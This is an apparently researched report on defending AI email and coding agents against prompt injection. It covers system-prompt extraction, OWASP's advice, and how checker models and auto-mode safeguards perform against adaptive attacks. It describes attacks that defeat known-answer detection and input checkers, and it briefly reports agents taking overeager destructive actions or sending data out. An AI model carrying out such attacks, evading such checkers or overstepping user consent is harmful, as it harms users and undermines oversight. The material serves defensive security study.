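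Other defences screen the questions instead of the answers. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, which tries to recognise extraction attempts before they reach the model. Its developers say that a drop in measured leakage does not establish that a prompt will stay secret. General injection detectors may not help much. Yang and colleagues tested one that caught only 38% of extraction attempts. No question filter can stop an attacker from reconstructing the prompt from the model's ordinary answers without also blocking legitimate users.

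A developer can also give the attacker something else to find. One option is a decoy, a fake prompt for the model to reveal in place of the real one. Another is to replace the written prompt with a learned list of numbers that has a similar effect on the model but doesn't consist of words. Yang and colleagues compared these with an output detector on small models from 2023 and 2024. They scored leakage from 1 (least) to 10, and the quality of answers to normal questions from 1 to 10 (best):

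| Defence | Leakage | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy prompt | 5.3–6.2 | 6.3–7.2 |
| Output detector | 2.5–5.9 | 4.0–5.6 |
| Learned replacement | 1.1–2.0 | 4.0–5.3 |

The decoy did about as badly as adding more instructions. The learned replacements almost eliminated leakage, but they made the applications noticeably worse, because they imitate the original prompt from a limited set of examples and lose whatever the examples don't cover. Yang and colleagues' defence keeps the written prompt and adds learned numbers after it. They report similar protection, with usability more than 33% better on average. These methods need access to the model's internals, so a developer who rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic can't use them unless the provider offers them. They also hide only the prompt's wording, so an attacker can still learn from the agent's behaviour, which stays the same if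 a replacement works well.

### Developers who publish their prompts

Some developers have stopped trying to hide their prompts. Anthropic made a version of Claude 3's prompt public in March 2024, and since August of that year it has regularly published the prompts for its Claude apps. Google and OpenAI publish the source code of Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, which includes the prompts.

xAI began posting Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in May 2025. An unauthorised change to the prompt had just caused Grok to bring up an inflammatory political topic in unrelated conversations. The company said that it wanted the public to be able to review changes, and that it hoped this would strengthen trust in Grok. That is a different concern from Kerckhoffs's, which was security.

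Publishing system prompts has also made extraction research more reliable, because researchers can compare the extracted text with the true prompt. In Zheng and colleagues' survey, only Grok produced actual prompt text, and xAI had already published Grok's prompt.

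## Does a secret prompt stop an attack?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that nobody can keep a system prompt secret with current technology. Even if the developer of Dana's email assistant managed to, the model would still read the stranger's message, including the passage about bank statements. Secrecy only limits what the attacker knows about the assistant, so its value depends on what the prompt contains and what an attacker could do with that knowledge.

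### OWASP's 2025 argument

OWASP tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Its 2025 risk list gives leaked prompts their own entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*.

OWASP argues that when a leaked prompt leads to real harm, the developer had already made some other mistake. The prompt may have contained a password, which shouldn't have been there, or the developer may have relied on the model to decide who can do what, and the leak showed the attacker how to persuade it to grant access. Hiding the prompt fixes neither mistake. OWASP wants programs outside the model to check permissions, because these checks need to be deterministic and auditable, and language models are neither. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that correctly denies access 99%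 of the time still fails 1% of the time, and an attacker can exploit those failures.

OWASP adds that attackers will "almost certainly" work out many of the rules from how the application behaves. This is less convincing for rules that ordinary use never triggers, like the history assistant's keyword.

### What a leak costs

Developers put things like credentials, business rules, safety instructions and commercially valuable work in prompts, and leaking some of these does much more harm than leaking others.

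A leaked credential is the most straightforward case, because whoever has the key to a mapping service can use it from their own computer without going near the agent again. Credentials do need secrecy, but a prompt is a bad place to keep them. In *Nevan*, a test of secrets planted in system prompts, eight in ten LLMs leaked them (*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, 2026). OWASP recommends keeping credentials in systems that the model doesn't access directly. In Dana's case, the model would write a call to the send tool, and the program that executes the call would supply the mailbox password, so the model would never read the password and couldn't leak it. This wouldn't have protected the bank statements, because that attack used the send tool and didn't need the password.

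Business rules are harder to assess. OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt limits transactions to $5,000 a day, and warns that an attacker who learns the limit could get around it. The risk depends on whether the bank's payment system enforces the limit. If it does, knowing the number doesn't help anyone exceed it. If only the chatbot enforces it, a customer could try to talk the chatbot into a $50,000 transfer without knowing the number.

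Sometimes an attacker who knows a rule can find a way to satisfy it. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* describes a support chatbot whose prompt sends customers with a certain tier code to a premium service. An attacker who reads the prompt can claim to have that code. Knowing the code wouldn't help the attacker if a program looked up each customer's tier in the account records. Dana's assistant has a similar weakness, since a stranger who knows that it handles invoice queries without asking her can write a message that looks like one.

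*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) measured how poorly a rule can perform against messages that satisfy it. Email agents had to decide whether to follow the links in 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 harmless ones, all synthetic. One system prompt told the model to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the harmless ones. But the domains matched in 73 of the phishing emails, and it caught only 30.1% of those. By these figures, about 51 of its 63 misses were emails that satisfied the rule. When models explained why they had let such an email through, 98% of the explanations were consistent with trusting the matching domains.

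Litvak tested phishing, which is meant to fool people, rather than injection. Litvak also didn't compare attackers who knew the rule with attackers who didn't, so secrecy might have helped against some of them. But comparing domains is a standard way to spot phishing, so a competent attacker could guess the rule without seeing the prompt. Litvak proposes giving the agent outside information, such as the domain's age. An attacker who knows about that check still has to find an old domain.

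In one of OWASP's scenarios, a model's prompt forbids offensive content, external links and running code. An attacker extracts the prompt, then uses an injection to overcome these prohibitions and run code on the system. The attacker learns from the prompt exactly which prohibitions to overcome, but someone who wanted to run code would probably have discovered the relevant one at the first refusal. If the application never needs to run code, the developer can remove that ability, and this attack would then fail even if the attacker had read the prompt.

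Safety instructions can still be worth writing. With a security-first prompt, the 11 models in Litvak's test let through an average of 7% of phishing emails, compared with 55% with a prompt that emphasised efficiency. With the security-first prompt, they also blocked 57% of harmless mail, which is too much for practical use. The phishing emails were the same for both prompts and weren't written in response to either, so the improvement came from the instructions themselves, not from hiding them.

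A leaked prompt can hurt a developer commercially even if no attack follows. Li and colleagues describe system prompts as critical intellectual property, because a rival who recovers one can copy the service at almost no cost. One of their test prompts told a warehouse assistant to check stock, forecast demand if fewer than ten units remained, and reorder if demand looked high. Their extraction method recovered every structural keyword in it. Secrecy is a sensible way to protect this kind of work, though the developer could also move the reordering rule into ordinary code that the model never reads. But copying a prompt doesn't compromise anyone's agent, so a developer may have a good commercial reason to hide a prompt without having a security reason.

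### From system prompts to hidden context

On 3 August 2026, OWASP (2026) replaced System Prompt Leakage, seventh in the 2025 edition of its LLM Top 10, with a broader entry, Hidden Context Exposure, now ranked eighth. The advice is firmer than before. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the new edition as telling practitioners to "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable" and to treat nothing in that context as a secret.

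*Hidden context* means everything the model reads that the application doesn't show to the user. It includes the system prompt, policy documents that the application retrieves, other instructions from the developer, and *tool schemas*, which describe each tool and the inputs it accepts. The old name could have misled a developer who took it literally into moving a password from the system prompt to a tool's description, where the model would still read it.

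Tool schemas matter more for agents than for chatbots. In another of SecureFlag's scenarios, an attacker recovers only the schemas. They contain no passwords, and the attacker hasn't broken any rule yet, but now knows the tools' names and what each one accepts. With Dana's assistant, the attacker could learn that the send tool accepts attachments. SecureFlag's definition also covers context that an attacker infers or reconstructs, so context can leak even if its exact wording never gets out.

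According to Invicti, the new entry treats exposure mainly as an amplifier of other risks. Its severity scale runs from informational, where the context contains nothing an attacker can use, to critical, where a leak can let an attacker run code or steal large amounts of data. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, supports this view with research by the security company Akamai on more than 170 real assistants. Some refused direct requests for sensitive information but still revealed their tools, limits or sources of knowledge, which could turn a generic attack into a targeted one. Akamai is about to sell a detector for probing of this kind. Meiri doesn't say how much more often the targeted attacks succeed.

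### How much does the prompt help an attacker?

Li and colleagues tested whether knowing the system prompt helps an attacker. They attacked GPT-4o chatbots with an injection meant to make the model print a harmless fixed phrase, first without a recovered prompt and then with prompts recovered by six extraction methods. The chatbots used the same 150 system prompts as the extraction tests.

| Source of the recovered prompt | Keywords recovered | Injection success | Gain in percentage points |
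|---|---|---|---|
| No recovered prompt | – | 13.3% | – |
| output2prompt | 0.3% | 40.7% | 27.3 |
| PRSA | 4.8% | 52.7% | 39.3 |
| Direct requests | 16.5% | 54.0% | 40.7 |
| RTS | 20.0% | 66.7% | 53.3 |
| T-GPS | 10.4% | 70.7% | 57.3 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 30.9% | 76.7% | 63.3 |

A recovered prompt was associated with a gain of 27 to 63 percentage points. The 6.0% in the paper's abstract is the margin between the new method and the best competing method. The discussion reports a 6.67% improvement for the weakest method, but the paper's results imply 27 points.

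The attacks with and without a recovered prompt also used different wording, so the gain isn't all due to knowing the prompt. Li and colleagues don't report a control that combines the wording used with recovered prompts and an invented prompt. The closest comparison is output2prompt, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov's method of recovering prompts from ordinary answers. It recovered almost none of the keywords, yet injection success tripled. Either a vague idea of the chatbot's role was enough to help, or much of that increase came from the wording.

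If output2prompt's text was useless to the attacker, the wording accounts for 27 points and better knowledge of the prompt for up to 36 more, which would still be a large effect. But the effect doesn't rise steadily with the amount recovered, since T-GPS found about half as many keywords as RTS and did slightly better. Li and colleagues suggest that an injection depends mostly on a few important constraints and can still work despite mistakes in the rest.

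They also tried to stop the six phone, browser and desktop agents from finishing their users' tasks. They report that using the recovered prompts greatly increased the attacks' success, except on BrowserUse, where performance dropped. The prompts gave the attacker the names of particular actions, which a generic injection would lack.

An attacker who knows less about the prompt can also make up for it by trying more often. At a success rate of 13.3% per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 76% chance of at least one success, almost the same as one attempt with the best recovered prompt. The comparison is rough because repeated attempts on one chatbot aren't independent, but it suggests that hiding the whole prompt multiplies the attacker's work by about ten. Adding one random letter to a cipher key would multiply it by 26.

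Another test found that inside knowledge helped attackers much less. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) used injections to obtain personal data from agents working on other tasks. An attack that referred to the user and the model only in general terms succeeded 12.69% of the time. Using their correct names added 4.1%, presumably percentage points, and guessing the names wrongly made the attack slightly less successful. Names are less informative than a full set of instructions, and an attacker can often find the user's name in an email signature anyway. So this result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues', but it does show that some information about an agent helps an attacker very little.

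Neither experiment isolated the effect of knowing the true prompt, so how much it helps an attacker is still uncertain. But attacks can succeed without it. In both tests, an attacker with no inside knowledge succeeded about one time in eight.

### Secrets that act like keys

A developer can also put a secret random string, unrelated to the agent's job, into the model's input. The string is easy to replace and practically impossible to guess, so it looks much more like a key than a system prompt does.

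Such a string can mark where untrusted text begins and ends. An attacker who learns a marker that never changes can imitate it and make hostile text look as if it came from the developer. If the program picks a new random marker for every request, the attacker can't know which one to imitate.

This solves the problem of forged markers, but the stranger's message to Dana doesn't need to forge anything. It can influence the model from between two genuine markers, because the markers only show where the message is and don't determine how the model responds to it. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) includes markers in a group of defences that earlier work found to have limited effectiveness, and which can also make a system worse at handling harmless input. The paper doesn't give a separate figure for random markers.

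*Known-answer detection* is more ingenious, because it tries to use a model's tendency to follow injected instructions to detect them. Before an email reaches the agent, a program gives a checker model a random code, an instruction to repeat the code and ignore the text that follows, and then the email. If the checker returns the code, the program treats this as a sign that the email didn't divert the checker, and passes the email to the agent. If the checker returns anything else, the program treats this as a sign that the checker followed an instruction in the email, and blocks the email.

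This check produces many misses and false alarms when the checker is an ordinary model. A version called DataSentinel therefore trains the checker to be easier to divert, so that an injection will nearly always stop it from returning the code. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on published defences, notes that DataSentinel's developers reported a miss rate close to zero, even against some adaptive attacks.

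Choudhary and colleagues then designed an attack to exploit how known-answer detection works. The detection rate fell as low as 1.5%, and the injected task succeeded up to 88% of the time. The attack didn't require access to the model's internals or an automated search for effective wording.

The code was random and the attacker never learned it. But the checker could read both the code and the email, and the defence relied on it obeying instructions in the email, so an attacker could make it give the correct answer without knowing that answer. Training the checker to be more easily diverted made this easier. A longer code wouldn't have helped, because the attacker didn't need to guess it.

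Devices that hold real keys also have to process messages from people they can't trust. A bank card's chip, for example, may receive input from a dishonest shop's terminal. The chip can handle this because a fixed program controls how it uses its key, and the terminal can request only a few operations. Cryptographers had to learn to design for untrusted input. Choudhary and colleagues point out that early definitions of secure encryption covered only the encrypted text and missed attacks in which someone submits texts of their own choosing for decryption. A language model has no short list of permitted operations on the secrets in its input, and anything it reads can affect what it does with everything else it has read.

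### The case for hiding the prompt

Keeping a prompt secret takes little effort and has some effect. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) found that instructions not to disclose the prompt were effective against the attacks it tested, and that filtering the output reduced leakage. A developer can add both defenses in an afternoon. They would be worth the effort even if they only made an attacker need ten times as many attempts, especially if someone is watching for failed ones.

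A secret prompt delays attackers for longer if they can't practise. Suppose Dana's firm built its assistant for its own staff, and the assistant never replies to strangers. An attacker can email it but can't see what it does with the message, so learning its rules by trial and error would be slow. If the assistant is a commercial product, the attacker can buy a subscription, send test messages to their own mailbox, and approach Dana only after something works. The assistant would use the same system prompt for both mailboxes, and Dana's firm would see none of the practice.

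When attackers have to practise on the real system, their questions may reveal what they are doing. Meiri argues that a series of harmless-looking questions about an assistant's tools, permissions and refusals can be the first stage of an attack, and that detecting it lets the owner respond before anything worse happens. SecureFlag similarly recommends logging attempts to expose the context and limiting their rate. If the developer publishes the prompt, attackers have less reason to ask these questions, and the owner loses that warning.

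Filter settings are probably the best security details to keep secret. An attacker who knows exactly where a filter draws the line can stay just on the permitted side of it. The owner can also move the line from time to time, like Swire's pits. Secrecy works better if the filter is separate from the agent, because then the agent doesn't need to read the settings and can't disclose them.

Hiding a filter's rules can also hide their faults. In Litvak's main set of harmless emails, 98.4% had links that matched the sender's domain, so the domain rule looked very accurate. In real mail the two often don't match, for instance when a colleague shares a document stored on another company's site. When Litvak tried the rule on 100 such harmless emails, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% and xAI's Grok 4.1 blocked 89%. An office worker who could read the rule would probably have spotted the problem at once, so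 developers who keep such rules secret should at least show them to some of the people whose mail they will filter.

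## How well does one model check another?

Unlike a secret prompt, a checker can still protect an agent when the attacker knows the rules. If Dana's firm used one, the stranger would have to get past a second model even after learning every rule in the assistant's system prompt. How much this protects Dana depends on which text the checker reads and when it runs.

### Four kinds of checker

An *input checker* screens text before the agent reads it. When the assistant opens the stranger's message, the surrounding program passes the message to the checker, which scores how closely it resembles an injection. If the score is above a threshold, the program withholds the message or attaches a warning. Many input checkers are small models that are inexpensive to run and were trained on both harmless text and known attacks. They can detect text that addresses an AI assistant or resembles earlier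 attacks. But an input checker usually has no information about what Dana asked for or what the assistant will do next. People email offices every day to ask for documents, and the checker has to classify this request as legitimate or not from the message alone.

An *answer checker* reads what the agent is about to show its user. This suits a chatbot, which can only do harm through its words, but it comes too late for Dana's assistant. The program has already sent the bank statements by the time the model writes its summary. The summary mentions four routine messages, so a checker would find nothing to flag.

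An *action checker* judges whether a tool call fits the user's request before the call runs. This is the kind that could stop Dana's assistant from sending the bank statements to an outside address. It doesn't have to recognise the stranger's message as an attack, and it could catch the same mistake even if there were no attacker. It can't catch harm that needs no tool call. For example, if a message led the assistant to tell Dana that a fake invoice was genuine, she might pay it herself.

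The designer must also decide how much of the agent's history the action checker reads. With the full history, the checker could trace the outside address to a stranger's email, but it would have to read that email to do so. A *shielded checker* gets the user's request and the proposed action, but no outside text.

### How hostile text misleads a checker

A checker that reads the stranger's message has the same problem as the agent, because the attacker's text can change its verdict. Known-answer detection failed this way.

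A checker can also work as its developer intended and still miss an attack because it looks like ordinary mail. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that many successful injections weren't obviously harmful and didn't openly try to override the user. The checkers it tested couldn't have flagged these texts without blocking many more harmless ones. Anthropic accepted more false alarms in its filters against misuse of Claude Fable 5. It says it widened the "safety margin" around prohibited requests, so the filters block some harmless requests to be more confident of catching harmful ones.

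To compromise an agent protected by an input checker, an attacker needs one text that both passes the checker and manipulates the agent. That should be harder than compromising the agent alone. But researchers found in 2017 that attackers could fool an image classifier and the detector meant to catch such attacks at the same time, which gave reason to doubt it would be much harder.

### What shielding costs in information

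Claude Code's auto mode is a deployed system with a shielded checker. The coding agent used to ask its user before running most commands, and users approved 93% of these requests. A checker now makes most of these decisions, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A rule layer first allows actions it treats as low-risk, such as reading files or editing code in the user's project. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to the checker, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 model. Its instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as sending internal data to outsiders or disabling logging.

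The program gives this checker the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes everything the tools returned, because that is where hostile text gets in. It also removes the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't sway the verdict. Suppose the agent reads a file that tells it to post the user's passwords to a website, and the agent tries to. The checker never reads the file, but it can still recognize the problem because the user didn't ask for passwords to be sent anywhere.

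Shielding a checker mainly removes information about where things came from. Anthropic's example is an agent that cancels a job with a particular number. If the user never gave the number, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Dana's assistant would raise this problem constantly. When it replies to a real supplier, a shielded checker sees the address and the attachment but not the supplier's email, so it can't tell whether the address is right. The checker will either block a lot of legitimate replies or approve some that go to the wrong person. Showing the checker the email would help, but would also let whoever wrote the email influence it.

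Developers can supply some of the missing information from sources that an outsider is less likely to control. Anthropic later gave the checker facts such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

Anthropic's checker also did better on a test of overeager actions when it didn't see the agent's messages or the tool results, perhaps because a shorter record is easier to judge. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

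Google uses a similar design in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a "User Alignment Critic", a separate Gemini model that approves or rejects each action the browsing agent proposes. The critic reads only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content. If it rejects an action, the agent makes a new plan, and after repeated failures the agent can return control to the user. Parker accepts that the critic has less context than the agent but says its job is simpler. An input checker also screens every page, though Parker says it can't flag everything.

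Parker claims only that web content can't poison the critic *directly*. It could still influence the critic indirectly, because the critic judges an action proposed by an agent that has read the page. Google Cloud is less careful and says that if an injection tries to hijack the agent, the critic "vetoes the action instantly". Neither account gives a miss rate or a false alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how often the critic stops a hijacked agent.

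### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode. The checker works in two stages. It first reads the record and outputs a single token, yes or no, under instructions to block the action if in doubt. If it flags the action, it rereads the record and writes out its reasoning before giving a final decision.

| | False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
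|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only cancel a block, so it lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate. The two-stage design also saves computation. On ordinary work the checker reasons at length about fewer than one action in ten, and it can reuse most of the computation from the first stage. Anthropic says the checks add a small number of tokens per tool call, and in August 2026 it stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for them. It hasn't given a figure for the delay.

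At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if errors are independent. Anthropic limits the disruption by returning the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and asks the user.

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, asking an agent to tidy up proposed code changes doesn't necessarily mean agreeing to let it overwrite their history. None of the 52 cases was an injection. The synthetic thefts are closer to the attack on Dana, but nobody adapted them to get past the checker.

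An outside test on ambiguous requests produced much worse figures. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises 128 scenarios in which a user asked for something like a cleanup of old branches without saying exactly what the agent could delete. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that went too far, or 81%, and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. The published rates imply that about 51 of the 115 never reached the checker, because the rules had already allowed them. For actions that did reach it, the miss rate was 70.3%. The scenarios were deliberately hard, and another Claude model did much of the grading, so these figures aren't estimates for normal use, but they show how much a miss rate depends on the choice of cases.

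Auto mode compares well with the people it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each asked, partway through a coding session, to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 commands auto mode let through, the testers stopped only six. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than Dana would with her firm's bank statements. But users in normal work now approve 97% of requests, so they probably don't read them closely either.

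### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Most published tests of defences have used fixed lists of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, instead describes attacks adapted to each of 12 published defences. It appeared in October 2025 and later at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Some of the new attacks came from automated methods that used feedback to revise their attempts, and others came from a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The success rate rose above 90% against most of the defences.

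Six of the 12 don't use a checker. They change the agent's prompt or its training:

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off parts of the input | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 2% | 96% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | Near zero for most such defences | 100% |
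| RPO | Adds an optimised prompt against jailbreaks | Near zero for most such defences | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Near zero for most such defences | 100% |

Four others are input checkers. Protect AI, PIGuard and PromptGuard are small classifiers whose developers trained them in similar ways, and Model Armor is a commercial Google product. The team tested them on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks that includes email, messaging and travel booking. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the results were:

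| Checker | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median attempts to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard was the most effective against attacks, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. The medians slightly understate PIGuard's effect because they leave out cases where the attacker never succeeded. PromptGuard stopped almost no attacks, though it hardly affected ordinary work. Protect AI sometimes mistook the data for an attack and removed it, and the team excluded tasks where this made it impossible for the attacker to succeed.

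The remaining two defences look for a change in a model's behaviour. The new attack got past DataSentinel, the version of known-answer detection whose developers had reported almost no misses, every time. MELON runs the agent's model a second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request. If the model makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from the outside text. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

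These attackers had advantages that the stranger emailing Dana wouldn't have. The automated search could make up to 800 attempts per task and received each checker's confidence score after every attempt, which a stranger normally wouldn't get. The human participants had less information, because nobody told them which defences were in place, though they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. They still found hundreds of injections that worked despite the checkers. Together, they succeeded in all 29 scenarios used to compare people with the automated search, which succeeded in 69% of them.

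In one competition task, a larger share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard than without it for five of the six models. The checker is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Participants earned prizes for shortening attacks that already worked, and different people tried different versions of the task, so the share of successful submissions partly reflects who kept submitting. The automated results are better for comparing defences.

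### Why fixed tests give the wrong answer

The results for GPT-5 Mini, a newer agent model, show the problem with fixed tests most clearly. The standard AgentDojo attack never succeeded against it, with or without a checker, so that test couldn't distinguish the checkers from each other or from having no checker. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time with no checker, 75% with PromptGuard, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard.

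Checkers can also lose nearly all their accuracy when someone adapts to them. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences on 100 injection cases with two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Every defence they tried had an attack success rate above 50% once they adapted the attack. Three of the eight were input checkers:

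- A classifier trained to spot injections caught 61% of the original attacks. After adaptation it caught 1% with Vicuna as the agent and 10% with Llama.
- A language model that answered yes or no to whether a text contained an attack caught 34% of the originals with Vicuna, and none of the adapted ones.
- A filter for improbable text, which aims to catch the gibberish that some automated attacks produce, caught 1% of the adapted attacks. The researchers had set its threshold so that it wouldn't flag any of the originals.

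Zhan and colleagues assumed that the attacker could inspect the internals of both the agent and the checker. That assumption is realistic for downloadable models but not for models that run on a company's own servers. The models they tested were also small and are now old. *The Attacker Moves Second* is more relevant to current systems because it got similar results against larger commercial models without access to their internals.

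The original attacks succeeded only 9% of the time against the undefended Llama agent, far less often than adaptive attacks did against the defended one. The defences may still have helped. To find out, we'd have to compare adaptive attacks with and without each defence, as in the AgentDojo results.

An attacker can adapt without access to any internals, just by reading the replies. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, set three models against each other as attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds, and could use what happened in each round to plan the next. They ran 315 contests against each defender:

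| Defender | Attacks that succeed in round 1 | Attacks that succeed within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have found almost no weaknesses, and success was still rising at round 15. We can't tell from these totals how much the attackers learned. For Gemini, 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time, close to the actual total of 16.8%. But Jain and colleagues tested this directly on three scenarios. Attackers that kept a record of earlier rounds won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that started afresh each time won none with the same number of attempts.

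The defenders normally had no memory of earlier rounds, like an input checker that judges each email separately. When the researchers gave them that memory, attack success fell from 57% to 31% in the tested scenarios. A checker with a record of recent messages might benefit in the same way, though the defenders here were single models with no tools and no separate checker.

In some scenarios, the defender had a checker's job, such as deciding whether to accept a research paper. The researchers added a paragraph telling the defenders to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it. Successful attacks fell from 13 out of 45 to none in the paper-review scenario, even though the attacker could adapt, but stayed at 18 out of 45 in a scenario about protecting a password. Better instructions can therefore fix a particular weakness in a model's judgement, but someone has to know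 about the weakness first.

### What a beatable checker can still do

Dana's firm probably won't face a research team with 800 attempts and a prize fund. Most of the injections Google found on the web were crude, and *The Attacker Moves Second* concedes that checkers can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Some checkers do this much better than others. PIGuard cut the success rate of the standard attack on Gemini from 30% to 0%, while PromptGuard only cut it to 26%. Before buying a checker for this purpose, a firm should at least test it on common attacks and on its own ordinary mail.

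With a checker, attackers also need more attempts, though not many more in these tests. On Gemini, the median rose from 13 attempts to between 21 and 46, or about 1.6 to 3.5 times as many. A program can make 46 attempts very quickly, but the increase matters more if each attempt is an email that somebody might notice.

The strongest argument for an imperfect checker may be that it can alert staff. An attacker who needs dozens of attempts will usually set off some alarms, and the firm can block the sender or switch the assistant off before one succeeds. This works only if the attacker practises on the firm's own system rather than a private copy of the same product, and if staff can take the alarms seriously, which is difficult when most are false. One solution is Auto mode's rule of stopping after three refusals in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would happen by chance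 about once in 16 million sets of three actions. In practice they will cluster, because a refused agent tends to try something similar, but three refusals in a row are still a much better reason to call someone than one.

### Newer models, with and without safeguards

Developers have begun to publish attack success rates with their safeguards on and off. These safeguards often combine checkers with other measures, so the difference isn't always due to a checker alone.

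| Agent and setting | What the figure measures | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | Share of an adaptive attacker's attempts that succeed | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | Chance of a success within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | Share of 720 attempts that succeed | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, Claude Code | Share of 720 attempts on each model that succeed | 0.09% on average | 0% |

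The browser figures come from Anthropic, whose attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. An older set of safeguards had only reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 7.6%, so the design of safeguards evidently matters a great deal. VentureBeat took the computer-use figures from Anthropic's documentation for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. The safeguards helped, but an attacker with 200 attempts still had a better than even chance of succeeding. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, even without safeguards.

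The last two rows come from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each on every model. Anthropic emphasises that no attack succeeded against its models in auto mode, but the average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09% over three models, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The checker therefore had almost nothing to catch, and the test provides very little evidence of how good it is. The result for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is more informative about checkers. Its automatic review mode blocked about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and OpenAI has since released a new version of that mode. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to any of the systems in the test.

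Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's checker by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The first version of the checker missed 12% of them. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the checker, and Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks that Apollo had withheld. The overall miss rate fell to 7%. On the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the first version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the first version had caught.

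The agents themselves have become much harder to compromise. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that without production safeguards the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

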